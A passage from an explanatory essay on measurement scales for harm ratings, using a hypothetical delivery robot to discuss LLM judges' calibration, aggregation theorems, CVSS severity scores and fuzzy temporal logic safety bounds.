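Sachdeva and Boudol's study deals more directly with harm. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions range from whether a comment is negative or disrespectful to whether it calls for violence or genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. The researchers then fitted one Rasch scale to the people's answers and another to the models'.

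The people's scale and the models' scale put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The spacing between questions matched less well. It was similar for the questions about respect, insult and attack, but those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much farther apart on the models' scale. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of each group saw violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models called it genocidal. A bound near the top of such a scale would rule out different comments depending on whose answers set the scale.

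The models' thresholds were worse still. They rose in the right order on four questions, including those about sentiment and respect, but had no overall order on dehumanization, violence and genocide. If the threshold for "agree" lies above the threshold for "strongly agree", then "agree" is never the most likely answer, and raters tend to skip it. Dividing the score for "agree" by the highest possible score would still give it a degree of 0.75.

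This happened even though the models agreed closely about violence. On 70 reference comments, their agreement was 0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters can agree on which comments call for violence without using the intermediate answers consistently, perhaps because the question is close to yes-or-no. Genocide is a weaker example, since agreement was only 0.547. Human raters had trouble with the same question, and the collection's creators had already reduced its five answers to two because those raters' thresholds were miscalibrated.

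The researchers also used the 70 reference comments to place the models on the people's scale. All nine were less severe than the median person, which here means they were more likely to mark a comment as hateful. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This 1.09-logit gap means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring marks were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52). A company that upgraded its judge might therefore see its harm ratings fall without any change in its robot.

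Each model's severity also depended on the question and on the target of the comment, so a single correction for each model is not enough. Ratings departed significantly from the Rasch model's predictions in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, and in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. For example, all nine models were more likely to mark comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity implied. These departures violate invariance, the property that was supposed to make the distances between comments trustworthy. By the standards of the Rasch tradition, the models' ratings support the order of the comments much better than the distances between them.

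Differences between judges can even distort a ranking. Katoch and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of chatbots and corrected for the judge's preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for models from its own company. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one pair of chatbots in ten changed order. They argue that more comparisons would not help, because they would only narrow the uncertainty around a biased value. They acknowledge that their correction does not show that the resulting number measures the right thing.

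### The same order at different levels

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested whether judges that rank cases as people do also rate them at the same level. They used a survey in which workers rated AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant that the answer was acceptable without edits. They compared 4,501 of these ratings with those of 33 judges, each combining a language model with a way of instructing or training it.

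Twenty-five of the judges agreed with the workers' order in at least 60% of the pairs of answers that the workers had rated differently, counting ties as half. But the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9% of the answers, while the workers accepted 61.1%. Two judges with almost identical accuracy on pairs, 0.595 and 0.596, gave average marks that were 4.4 points apart.

The order was only roughly right. The best judge got 65.8% of the pairs right, while guessing would get half, and a simple word-counting model trained on the workers' ratings got 64.3%. Each answer was rated by only one worker, so some of the disagreement may come from random errors in the workers' ratings. Such errors cannot explain why all 33 judges gave average marks that differed significantly from the workers', with 29 of them lower.

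Even if a judge ranked the answers in exactly the same order as the workers, its ratings could still be consistently higher or lower than theirs. If a worker gives five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, they agree about the order of every pair, but the worker accepts the three answers marked 7 or higher and the judge accepts none. The judge with the largest shift in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, rated answers 3.23 points lower than the workers on average, or about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge of harm with the same shift would rate a broken wrist 0.2 instead of 0.6.

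The designers could correct a judge with a sample of human ratings, but the correction has to suit the claim they want to make. When Lyu and Thompson adjusted the judges' marks to predict the workers' marks, the error in the average almost disappeared, but the estimated share of answers at 7 or above was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge, because predictions of an average mark cluster near the middle. Predicting directly whether a worker would accept an answer cut that error to 0.1 points or less. A constant prediction that ignored the judge did about as well, so getting the share right does not show that the judge can recognize acceptable answers. Designers who want to claim "below 0.2" would need human judgements of cases near 0.2.

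### Changing only the numbers on the form

If a judge's marks were on an interval scale, asking for a number from 6.2 to 7.2 instead of 0 to 5 would make no difference once the marks were rescaled. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 ranges in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, keeping the answers, criteria and judge the same and converting all marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, was 97.4 when the range was 0 to 5, 89.9 when it was 0.74 to 1.48, and 88.3 when it was 0.3 to 0.7. The drop from 97.4 to 88.3 is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost half of the robot's bound of 0.2. Across six sets of tasks and all the ranges, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 range. Some of these differences may just be variation between runs.

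The judge's habits with round numbers explain the largest shifts:

| Range offered | Most frequent mark | Share of answers with that mark | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

The judge seems to have used 7.0 as a top mark even though the form went up to 7.2. Telling it to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of scores that were off by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. An excellent reply to an open-ended request is harder to recognize than a correct answer to a mathematics problem because it is a matter of judgement, as the harm of an incident often is.

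This experiment is strong evidence against treating raw scores as distances. It shows little about order, because Kim and colleagues compared scores, not rankings. The effect also varied widely between judges. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores on science and mathematics questions shifted by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

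Ratings of toxic language may be more stable. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to rate the same texts from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured consistency with a coefficient that falls when the levels differ, even if the order stays the same. The coefficient averaged 0.95 across the three ranges for toxicity, compared with 0.74 for open-ended conversation. Twelve people also rated a sample of 150 texts. Agreement between the people's and the models' average ratings was 0.853 for the 0-to-5 range, 0.805 for 0-to-10 and 0.840 for 0-to-100.

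These three ranges all start at zero and end at a round number, so they avoid the mismatch that caused the largest shifts in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This gives the robot's designers a good reason to use an ordinary form. It does not show that the form's marks are evenly spaced, because a judge can repeat the same uneven steps on every range.

### Answers known to be right or wrong

One way to check a judge's scale is to have the judge rate cases whose place on the scale is already known. Guerra and colleagues did this with 1,500 questions from three collections. Four small language models rated the truthfulness of one correct and one wrong answer to each question on a scale from 1 to 5, once without help and once with the correct answer provided.

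| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark for correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average mark for wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |

On average, the judges rated correct answers higher than wrong ones in both conditions. The gap between the two averages more than doubled from one condition to the other, although the answers were the same.

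Guerra and colleagues defined the ends of their scale using marks from the easier condition, in which judges saw the correct answer. They set correct answers at +1.5 and wrong ones at −1.5, which are stipulated values, like 0 and 1 for harm. The judges rated all the other answers in the study without seeing the correct one, so the researchers calibrated the scale under one condition and used it under another. Suppose we rescale the marks linearly so that the aided averages, 1.60 for wrong answers and 4.90 for correct ones, become 0 and 1. The unaided averages then become 0.22 for wrong answers and 0.70 for correct ones. A bound of "below 0.2" would therefore exclude the average unaided wrong answer, which should be at 0.

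The study's statistical model passed the usual technical checks, but Guerra and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a meaningful scale. The checks show that the estimates computed from the ratings are stable, but they cannot show whether the ratings reflect truthfulness.

There is no set of correct harm ratings to check a judge against, but the designers can still use reference cases. They could mix descriptions of an uneventful delivery, a bruised foot, a broken wrist and a death into every batch of incidents, without identifying them to the judge. If an upgraded judge rates the bruised foot 0.3 instead of 0.2, the designers will notice the change and can compare the other incidents with the bruised foot's new rating. This works only if the judge treats the reference cases like the rest of the batch. The models treat different target groups unevenly, which is a reason to test that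 condition with several kinds of harm. The designers would still have to compare steps to set the distances between the reference cases.

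## When averaging, summing and ranking degrees is meaningful

A judge gives each incident its own harm degree, but the building manager has to choose between driving policies for the robot, each of which produces many incidents. Suppose the designers offer two policies. Under policy A, nothing happens half the time (degree 0) and the robot breaks somebody's wrist the other half (0.6). Under policy B, it always bruises somebody's foot (0.2). With these degrees, which the designers assigned, the mean harm degree is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, so B looks safer.

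Taking the square root of every degree keeps the outcomes in the same order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The wrist's degree becomes 0.775 and the foot's becomes 0.447, so A's mean is 0.387 and B's is 0.447, and A now looks safer. If only the order of the degrees is meaningful, the designers can recommend either policy by choosing different numbers in the same order.

### The invariance requirement

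An aggregation function is a rule that turns several degrees into one, such as the mean, the median or the maximum. In 1959 Luce proposed a condition that such rules should meet, which he called the principle of theory construction. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, write it as an equation. If all the degrees lie on one common scale, the rule F has to satisfy

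F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = ψ(F(x₁, …, xₙ))

Here φ is any admissible renumbering of the degrees, and ψ is an admissible renumbering of the result that may depend on φ but not on the particular degrees. If the summary is meant to be a harm degree on the same scale as its inputs, ψ must equal φ. For ordinal scales, the equation means that if F gives one set of degrees a lower value than another, it must still do so after every increasing renumbering. Policies A and B show that the mean does not meet this condition.

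Some comparisons of means hold even when only the order of the degrees is meaningful. Suppose two policies have ten incidents each, and each list is sorted from least to most harmful. If the first policy's incident is no more harmful than the second's at every rank, its mean is no higher under any numbering that preserves the order. If the first policy's incident is more harmful at even one rank, some order-preserving renumbering gives that policy the higher mean. One such renumbering assigns values close to 0 to the second policy's incident at that rank and anything less harmful, and values close to 1 to the first policy's incident at that rank and anything more harmful. Policy A's incidents are less harmful than policy B's at the five lowest ranks and more harmful at the five highest, so the order alone cannot settle which policy has the lower mean.

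### Rules that need only an order

If harm degrees share an ordinal scale, any summary of them that is itself a harm degree must equal one of them, or else 0 or 1. Marichal (2002) gives a short proof in *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions*. Suppose a rule combines 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.4. We can renumber the scale, preserving its order, so that 0.2 and 0.6 stay fixed and 0.4 becomes 0.5. This leads to a contradiction, because the rule must still give 0.4 for the unchanged inputs but must also give 0.5, since the summary has to be renumbered with the scale.

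If the rule is also continuous, it either always gives 0, always gives 1, or can be built by repeatedly taking the smaller or the larger of two degrees, as in "the smaller of z and the larger of x and y". If we also require the rule to treat all its inputs alike, the only non-constant rules left are the order statistics, which are the smallest degree, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. The median of an odd number of degrees is the middle order statistic.

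The designers still have to choose a rank. With ten incidents per policy, a comparison at any of the five lowest ranks favours A, and a comparison at any of the five highest favours B. All ten comparisons are meaningful, so measurement theory gives no reason to choose one rank over another. A manager who cares most about the worst incident will choose the top rank and therefore prefer B.

The median has an advantage over the other order statistics because, as Marichal and Mesiar show, it is the only one that commutes with reversing the scale. Suppose a harmless incident, a bruised foot and a broken wrist have harm degrees of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the designers define safety as 1 minus harm. The broken wrist has the largest harm degree and the harmless incident has the largest safety degree, but the bruised foot has the median degree on both scales.

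A rule can pass the invariance test without being sensible. One discontinuous rule in Marichal's paper gives 1 if any degree is 1, and otherwise gives the smallest degree. It passes because 0 and 1 stay fixed, but it would give 0 to a robot that broke nine wrists and made one harmless delivery. The maximum is more sensible but still crude, since it gives 0.6 whether a wrist was broken in one of ten incidents or in all ten.

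Designers who want a finer rule can fill in a table by judgement. For two inputs on a scale without fixed ends, Marichal and Mesiar count only four invariant rules, which pick the first degree, the second, the smaller or the larger. But a table for the robot's five outcomes has 25 entries, one for each ordered pair, and each entry can be any of the five levels, so there are 5²⁵, or about 300 quadrillion, possible tables. The engineer could decide, for example, that two bruised feet together are as harmful as a broken wrist. That entry stays valid under any renumbering, because it is a new judgement about injuries and the designers can relabel the table along with the outcomes. The theorem restricts only rules that have to work on every ordinal scale without such judgements.

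### Means, totals and products

If the engineer's judgements of steps have established an interval scale, the designers can compare means, as they could with temperatures. They can also compare weighted means, or penalize erratic robots by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean.

*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) gives a further condition that narrows the choice. Suppose three raters each score three incidents. We can summarize each rater's scores and then combine the raters, or summarize each incident's scores and then combine the incidents. If both orders must always give the same result, raising a score must never lower the result, and the rule must treat all scores alike, only the minimum, the maximum and the mean remain. The median is ruled out because, if the raters give (0.2, 0.2, 0), (0.2, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0), the median of the raters'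 medians is 0.2, but the median of the incidents' medians is 0.

On an interval scale, totals of degrees, like sums of temperatures, can be compared only if both lists have the same length. For example, one broken wrist has a total of 0.6 and two bruised feet have a total of 0.4, but replacing each degree x with 0.5x + 0.5 reverses the order, giving 0.8 for the wrist and 1.2 for the feet. Comparing totals of lists of different lengths, or saying that one total is twice another, requires a ratio scale. The same is true of harm totalled over time.

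When inputs are on separate ratio scales with unrelated units, multiplying them gives a meaningful ranking, but adding them does not. Suppose one outcome causes 3 hours of pain and a loss of 100 euros, and another causes 1 hour and 110 euros. Adding gives 103 and 111. In minutes instead of hours, the sums are 280 and 170, and the ranking reverses. Multiplying gives 300 and 110 in hours, and 18,000 and 6,600 in minutes, so the ranking stays the same. The only continuous rules with this property are products of powers, such as x²y, multiplied by a constant. They measure harm poorly, because plain multiplication gives ten hours of pain a harm of zero if the victim loses no money.

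| Scales of the inputs | Rules that are meaningful | A statement that is not |
|---|---|---|
| One common ordinal scale | minimum, maximum, median and other order statistics | "A has a lower mean than B", unless A is at least as good at every rank |
| One common interval scale | also means and weighted means | "A's mean is twice B's" |
| One common ratio scale | also totals, and ratios of means or totals | "A's total is 5", with no unit named |
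| Independent ratio scales | products of powers | "x + y is higher for A" |
| Independent ordinal scales | one of the inputs alone, renumbered if desired | "A's worst dimension is worse than B's" |

Many engineers rank possible failures by a risk priority number, which is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the ratings would be right if they were independent ratio scales, but they are usually just ordered categories, so the last row of the table applies.

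### Harm with several dimensions

The robot can injure people, disclose private information and cost them money. Suppose the engineer ranks outcomes separately on each dimension, without comparing injuries with disclosures. A bruised foot has an injury degree of 0.2, and reading out a colleague's medical label has a privacy degree of 0.15. If the designers define overall harm as the maximum of the degrees, the bruised foot is more harmful. But they could just as well have published the square roots of the privacy degrees and left the injury degrees alone, since this keeps the ranking on each dimension the same. The disclosure would then have a degree of 0.39 and count as more harmful than the bruised foot. Taking the maximum is therefore not meaningful here, although it was when all the degrees were on one common scale.

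Few continuous rules for combining degrees are meaningful when each dimension has its own independent ordinal scale. Marichal and Mesiar state that such a rule is meaningful if and only if it is constant, or it depends on a single dimension and always rises or always falls as that dimension increases. They credit Kim with the first proof, for inputs that can be any real number.

A conflict between two dimensions shows why. Suppose overall harm never falls when one dimension gets worse, and the rule ranks an outcome with injury 0.6 and privacy 0.2 as more harmful than one with injury 0.2 and privacy 0.6. We can renumber the injury degrees so that 0.2 becomes 0.59 and 0.6 stays the same, and the privacy degrees so that 0.2 becomes 0.01 and 0.6 becomes 0.99. The ranking must not change, so a barely worse injury outweighs a vastly worse disclosure. By the same reasoning, injury decides every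 conflict, and privacy could at most break ties. But no single number can represent such a dictionary-style order when both dimensions vary continuously, so privacy has no effect on overall harm.

Continuity matters only because the degrees have fixed ends, 0 and 1. Without it, a rule could give 0 if every dimension is at 0, 1 if any dimension is at 1, and 0.5 otherwise. This rule uses all three dimensions, and no renumbering changes its results, but it gives both a scraped knee and a broken wrist 0.5.

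The theorem proves only that three separate rankings alone are not enough to weigh injury against privacy. The mildest remedy is to match the dimensions level by level. *Measure and integral with purely ordinal scales* (Denneberg and Grabisch, 2008) takes this approach to a related problem, connecting a scale of values and a scale of weights by an explicit map. If the engineer judges that reading out the medical label is exactly as harmful as a bruised foot, and matches the other levels in the same way, the designers can no longer renumber one dimension without the other. All the degrees then lie on one common ordinal scale, and "the worst dimension" has a meaning. Taking the worst dimension still cannot express that a broken wrist plus a disclosure is worse than a broken wrist alone.

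### Trading one harm against another

To capture that, the engineer has to compare whole outcomes that combine several harms. Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964, uses such comparisons to derive numbers for every dimension at once.

The designers pick one disclosure as a unit, such as the disclosure of a private phone number. They look for an injury exactly as harmful as the disclosure, which becomes the first injury in a series. The second is an injury as harmful on its own as the first injury and the disclosure together, and so on. Each injury therefore exceeds the one before by the harm of the disclosure. If a bruised foot turns out to be the second injury and a broken wrist the sixth, the step from no injury to the wrist is three times the step from no injury to the foot. The designers only have to judge which of two outcomes is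 more harmful, never the size of a step or a ratio.

The method works if the comparisons meet these conditions:

- The engineer can compare any two combined outcomes, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If one injury is worse than another alongside some disclosure, it is worse alongside every disclosure, and the same holds with the dimensions exchanged.
- If injury a with disclosure q is at least as harmful as b with p, and b with r is at least as harmful as c with q, then a with r is at least as harmful as c with p.
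- A suitable change in one dimension can offset any change in the other.
- A series of equal steps between two fixed levels always ends.

There are then functions f and g such that the order of f(injury) + g(privacy) matches the engineer's order. The designers may replace f with af + b and g with ag + c, but a has to be the same positive number in both. With these trade-offs, the theorem on independent ordinal scales no longer applies, because it assumes that the designers can stretch the privacy scale on its own. Any such stretching would now contradict the engineer's judgement that some injury and some disclosure are equally harmful.

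The third condition makes the structure testable because any additive scale must satisfy it. If we write the two premises as sums and add them, f(b) and g(q) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the conclusion. If an engineer's answers violate the condition, no additive scale fits them. But as with judged steps, exponentiating turns the sums into products that fit equally well, so the choice of addition is partly a convention.

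The conditions also exclude some reasonable views. A designer who thinks no disclosure could offset even a bruise rejects the fourth condition. An engineer who cannot rank a broken wrist against ringing in the ears violates the first, and will probably have more trouble ranking a broken wrist against a leaked diagnosis. Interactions between harms, like the one between two broken wrists, can violate the second. A broken laptop is normally a greater loss than a broken phone, but not for somebody with a broken leg who needs the phone to call for help. The designers could treat "injured and unable to call for help" as a separate outcome, but this would make their list longer.

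Even if everything goes well, the result reflects how one engineer weighs injuries against losses of privacy, and someone who has lost a job over a leaked diagnosis may weigh them very differently.

### How people combine degrees

The invariance theorems describe what someone may do with degrees. In 1980 Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and Peter Zysno studied what people actually do, by asking them how well things fitted two descriptions separately and how well they fitted a combined one. In one of their data sets the combined description was "ideal tile". Zimmermann and Zysno concluded that people neither take the smaller degree nor multiply, but let a high degree on one side compensate for a low one on the other. They proposed a mixture of "and" and "or":

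(xy)^γ · (1 − (1 − x)(1 − y))^(1 − γ)

The formula gives the product when γ = 1 and the matching t-conorm when γ = 0. Gediga and colleagues refitted it to the tile data and found a γ of 0.409. With that value, degrees of 0.2 and 0.6 combine to 0.33, which lies between the two, whereas no t-norm can give more than 0.2.

The formula accounted for 92.5% of the variation in the combined ratings, but a simpler rule, 0.674 times the smaller degree plus 0.326 times the larger, accounted for 94.2%. The simpler rule also gives 0.33 for degrees of 0.2 and 0.6. In the second data set, which used verbal descriptions, the product raised to a fixed power did best. The data therefore support compensation for tiles much better than they support any particular formula for it.

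None of these formulas is meaningful on an ordinal scale. The weighted mixture of the smaller and larger degrees needs an interval scale, and Zimmermann and Zysno's formula needs degrees that can't be renumbered at all. We can't conclude from the formulas' fit to people's ratings that the degrees contain more information than their order, because, as with the Rasch model, some other formula would fit the renumbered ratings just as well.

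Gediga and colleagues' own experiment, in which students rated shapes, colours and coloured shapes, can test whether people rate a combination by the smaller of its two degrees. The test does not depend on which numerals represent the degrees. On average, the students rated one colour 30% green. They rated a circle in that colour 46% as a "green circle", and a slightly flattened ellipse in the same colour 29%. They rated the ellipse alone 49% as a circle, so the colour had the smaller degree in both cases. If people took the smaller degree, the two coloured shapes would have tied, and no renumbering can turn 46 and 29 into a tie. A much flatter ellipse, rated 28% as a circle, got only 16% as a "green circle" in that colour, lower than the rating for either its shape or its colour.

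However, these are averages over many people, and averaging can hide the rule that each person follows. Gediga and colleagues show this with two imaginary subjects, who both rate a combination of two properties by adding two thirds of the smaller degree to one third of the larger. One rates an object 0.9 and 0.1 on the two properties, and the other rates it 0.1 and 0.9, so both rate the combination 0.367. Their ratings average 0.5 on each property, from which the rule predicts 0.5 for the combination instead of 0.367. The averages therefore don't fit the rule, although both subjects follow it exactly.

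In the real data, the best rule did change with the level of analysis. For averaged ratings of green circles, Zimmermann and Zysno's formula explained 97% of the variation and the weighted mixture 81%. For individual ratings across both colours tested, the mixture explained 52% and the formula 48%. The mixture put an average weight of about 0.81 on the smaller degree, so individuals came fairly close to a purely ordinal rule, though much of the variation in their ratings remained unexplained.

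If the robot's designers use the maximum over the dimensions of harm, they need only matched rankings, but the result may not agree with how people judge combined harms. To use a compensating formula instead, they have to show that the differences between degrees are real. They cannot choose between the formulas from experiments on tiles and green circles, because an object has to be both green and round to be a green circle, whereas an outcome can be harmful through injury alone.

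### Severity scores for software flaws

Organizations often do arithmetic on ordered categories. An unusually well-documented case in computer security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst puts a flaw into a category on each of eight dimensions, and an equation turns the categories into a score. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes version 3 as the most widely used, although version 4 is out.

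*Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the version 3.1 equation with its numbers. Three dimensions describe how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. "None" counts as 0, "low" as 0.22 and "high" as 0.56. For flaws whose effects stay within one security domain, the impact is

6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

which, apart from the factor of 6.42, is the t-conorm x + y − xy applied to three degrees. Four other dimensions describe how easy the attack is. The equation multiplies their numbers together and then by 8.22. Finally it adds ease to impact, caps the sum at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. *CRESS* (2026) points out that one can read the whole calculation as if the numbers were probabilities.

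The choice of 0.22 for "low" affects rankings. Take two flaws that are as easy to exploit as possible. One causes only a total loss of confidentiality and scores 7.5. The other causes a partial loss of all three properties and scores 7.3. If "low" were 0.25 instead, the categories would keep their order, but the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above the first.

Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, summarize the criticism that the official specification justifies neither the numbers for the categories nor the form of the equation, which for some flaws includes a term raised to the 15th power. One critique compared its claims to "faster + fastest = 6". Mell and colleagues agree that "such math is invalid in most cases", but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. In that case, it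 matters only that the ranking is right, not how the equation produces it.

They tested this with twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS. The experts compared pairs drawn from 66 flaw types, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. For each pair, they rated one type as much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe than the other. A voting procedure merged their answers into a single ranking with 16 levels. The researchers then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that agreed with this ranking. The scores changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 types was in the wrong severity class, with a score of 6.8 ("medium") where the experts' ranking implied 7.2 ("high").

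This is decent evidence that an unjustified formula can reproduce a ranking, but the experts maintain the system, so their agreement with it does not show that the ranking matches the damage that attacks cause. Mell and colleagues also did not test the other 2,430 types the equation applies to. They report the error in points, which treats distances between scores as meaningful, although their defence depends only on the order. An error smaller than the average can reverse the order of two flaws that are 0.1 points apart.

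The defence also doesn't cover every way people are likely to use the scores. A company that averages the CVSS scores of its computers and reports a fall from 6.1 to 5.8 is relying on the distances between scores. Replacing the scores with other numbers in the same order could make the average rise instead, just as taking square roots reversed the result for policies A and B.

Version 4.0 replaced the equation with a lookup table that, according to *CRESS*, puts the possible combinations of categories in order and numbers them from 0 to 10. The table makes clear where the ranking comes from, but the scores still look like measurements. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) had proposed a more radical alternative, in which organizations sort flaws by the action they require. Jonathan Spring, its first author, later co-wrote the defence of the equation.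 The security centre CERT/CC, which publishes the method, explains in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* that the method's inputs and outputs are both qualitative, with no unjustified shift to calculation. CERT/CC considers numbers more useful where data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure, but thinks the handling of software flaws does not yet meet either condition.

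The robot's designers could follow either example. They could fit a formula to the engineer's ranking of combined harms, check it on outcomes that the engineer ranked separately, and publish only the order. Or they could skip the formula and sort outcomes by what the manager should do about them, such as repainting the wall, filing a report or switching the robot off.

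## What the theorem "harm degree stays below 0.2" says

The designers' theorem about the robot involves no mean and no total. It limits the harm degree at each moment separately, which makes it less dependent on the type of scale than most statements about degrees. Written out, the theorem is:

for every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the model and every time t, h(sₜ) < 0.2

A state s describes everything the model tracks at one moment, such as the robot's position and speed, where people are standing and what damage is happening. A run is a sequence of states that the model allows, beginning with one of the model's initial states. The harm degree of the outcome in state s is h(s).

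### From a bound to a set of states

We can restate the theorem without degrees. Collect all the states with a harm degree below 0.2 into a set B. Each state either belongs to B or does not, so B is an ordinary set, known as a level set of h. Now replace "h(sₜ) < 0.2" with "sₜ belongs to B", which means the same thing. If we call a state reachable when it occurs at some time in some run, the theorem becomes:

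every reachable state belongs to B

For the robot, B contains the states in which nothing is harmed and those in which a wall gets scraped. Any constant above 0.1 and up to 0.2 gives the same set, so the designers could equally have announced a harm degree below 0.11.

Engineers prove statements of this form in the same way they prove that a lift never moves with its doors open. They look for a set of states that contains the initial states, lies inside B, and cannot be left by any step the model allows. B itself can usually be left, because it can include states where the robot has harmed nobody yet but is already rolling too fast towards somebody's foot. The designers might therefore use a smaller set, in which the robot also stands still whenever a person is within two metres. The degrees matter only for choosing B, so the same proof would work if somebody replaced them with a list of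 forbidden outcomes.

Model checking uses algorithms to test whether a model of a system meets a specification. Li and Li (2012), in *Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties Based on Possibility Measure*, use level sets to turn a model whose states have graded labels into one with yes-or-no labels. They copy every state once for each degree d that occurs in the model, and label each copy with the statements that are true in that state to degree d or more. In the copies for 0.2, states with a bruised foot, a broken wrist or a death are labelled "harmful". The robot's theorem then means that no reachable copy for 0.2 has this label.

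A threshold can turn much more complicated gradings into yes-or-no questions too. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, grade how well a run meets a specification, using functions such as weighted averages. In one example, a system gets 1 if it grants every request at once and keeps the grant for two steps, and 3/4 if it grants at once but for only one step. They translate such formulas into ordinary automata, which either accept or reject a run. But a bound on an average over time picks out a set of runs, and we can't check it one state at a time. We can check the robot's theorem that way because it concerns only the worst moment.

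### "Always" as a worst case

Temporal logic, the branch of logic for statements about what happens over time, writes "always φ" as Gφ. Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, in *Fuzzy Time in Linear Temporal Logic*, define its degree along a run as

v(Gφ) = v₀(φ) ⊗ v₁(φ) ⊗ v₂(φ) ⊗ …

Here vₜ(φ) is the degree of φ at time t, and ⊗ is the t-norm the designer chose for "and". "Always safe" thus means "safe now, and safe at the next moment, and so on".

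Suppose a scraped wall is safe to degree 0.9 and the robot scrapes a wall at ten moments in a row. If "and" takes the smaller degree, "always safe" has degree 0.9, the degree at the worst moment. If "and" multiplies, it has degree 0.35, and under Łukasiewicz's rule it has degree 0. Only the first rule matches the robot's theorem. That rule also uses only the order of the degrees, because an increasing renumbering never changes which moment is the worst.

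Khaled Ben Lamine and Froduald Kabanza introduced the worst-case version in 2000 to monitor mobile robots. *T-ILR* (2025) trains neural networks with a version that Donadello and colleagues defined for finite sequences. In *Time to Reason* (2026), Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues compared the three rules for "and" and found that the classical equivalences between temporal operators all hold only when "and" takes the smaller degree and "or" the larger. So designers who multiply degrees can't rely on all of these equivalences when they rewrite a specification.

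In *Gödel–Dummett linear temporal logic*, Aguilera, Diéguez and colleagues (2023) show that the worst-case version depends little on the numbers. They define the logic once with degrees from 0 to 1 and once with only an ordered set of points, where each statement holds at some of the points at any given time. Both definitions make exactly the same formulas valid. They convert degrees to points using level sets, where a statement holds at point x exactly when its degree is greater than x.

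Frigeri and colleagues object that judging by the worst moment allows no exceptions, so a single outage makes "this week no power outage happened" completely false. They add an operator for "almost always", which ignores a few bad moments but multiplies the result by a penalty for each one. If the penalty is 0.95, a robot that breaks someone's wrist once and is otherwise harmless is almost always safe to degree 0.95, while a robot that constantly scrapes walls, a harm of degree 0.1, gets only 0.9. If the designers square the harm degrees, the wall scraper gets 0.99 and ranks as safer. Some tolerance is reasonable for household appliances on a power grid, the application Frigeri and colleagues have in mind, but here the operator ignores a broken wrist. It also makes the ranking depend on more than the order of the harm degrees.

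Designers should also be careful about summarizing the worst case in a single number. Suppose the robot can bump into people in infinitely many ways, and the nth has a harm degree of 0.2 − 0.1/n. Every degree is below 0.2, but their supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, is exactly 0.2, so the claim "the supremum is below 0.2" is false. That claim also isn't meaningful on an ordinal scale. If we halve all the degrees below 0.2 and leave the others alone, the order stays the same and a bruised foot stays at 0.2, but the supremum drops to 0.1 and the claim becomes true.

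*Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (Li, 2025) deals with a similar difficulty. The values along an infinite run can all exceed a threshold while their limit equals it, so the paper avoids the problem by studying models with only finitely many values. The robot's five outcomes cause no trouble, but designers whose model has continuously varying harm should state the bound for every state.

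### The reference case

If harm degrees only rank harms, the designers can replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order. "Below 0.2" is then meaningful only if the 0.2 changes along with the other numbers, so 0.2 has to stand for the harm degree of a particular injury, such as a bruised foot.

| Numbering | Scraped wall | Bruised foot | Broken wrist | The guarantee | Outcomes that an unmoved "below 0.2" would allow |
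|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | below 0.2 | no harm, scraped wall |
| Square roots | 0.316 | 0.447 | 0.775 | below 0.447 | no harm |
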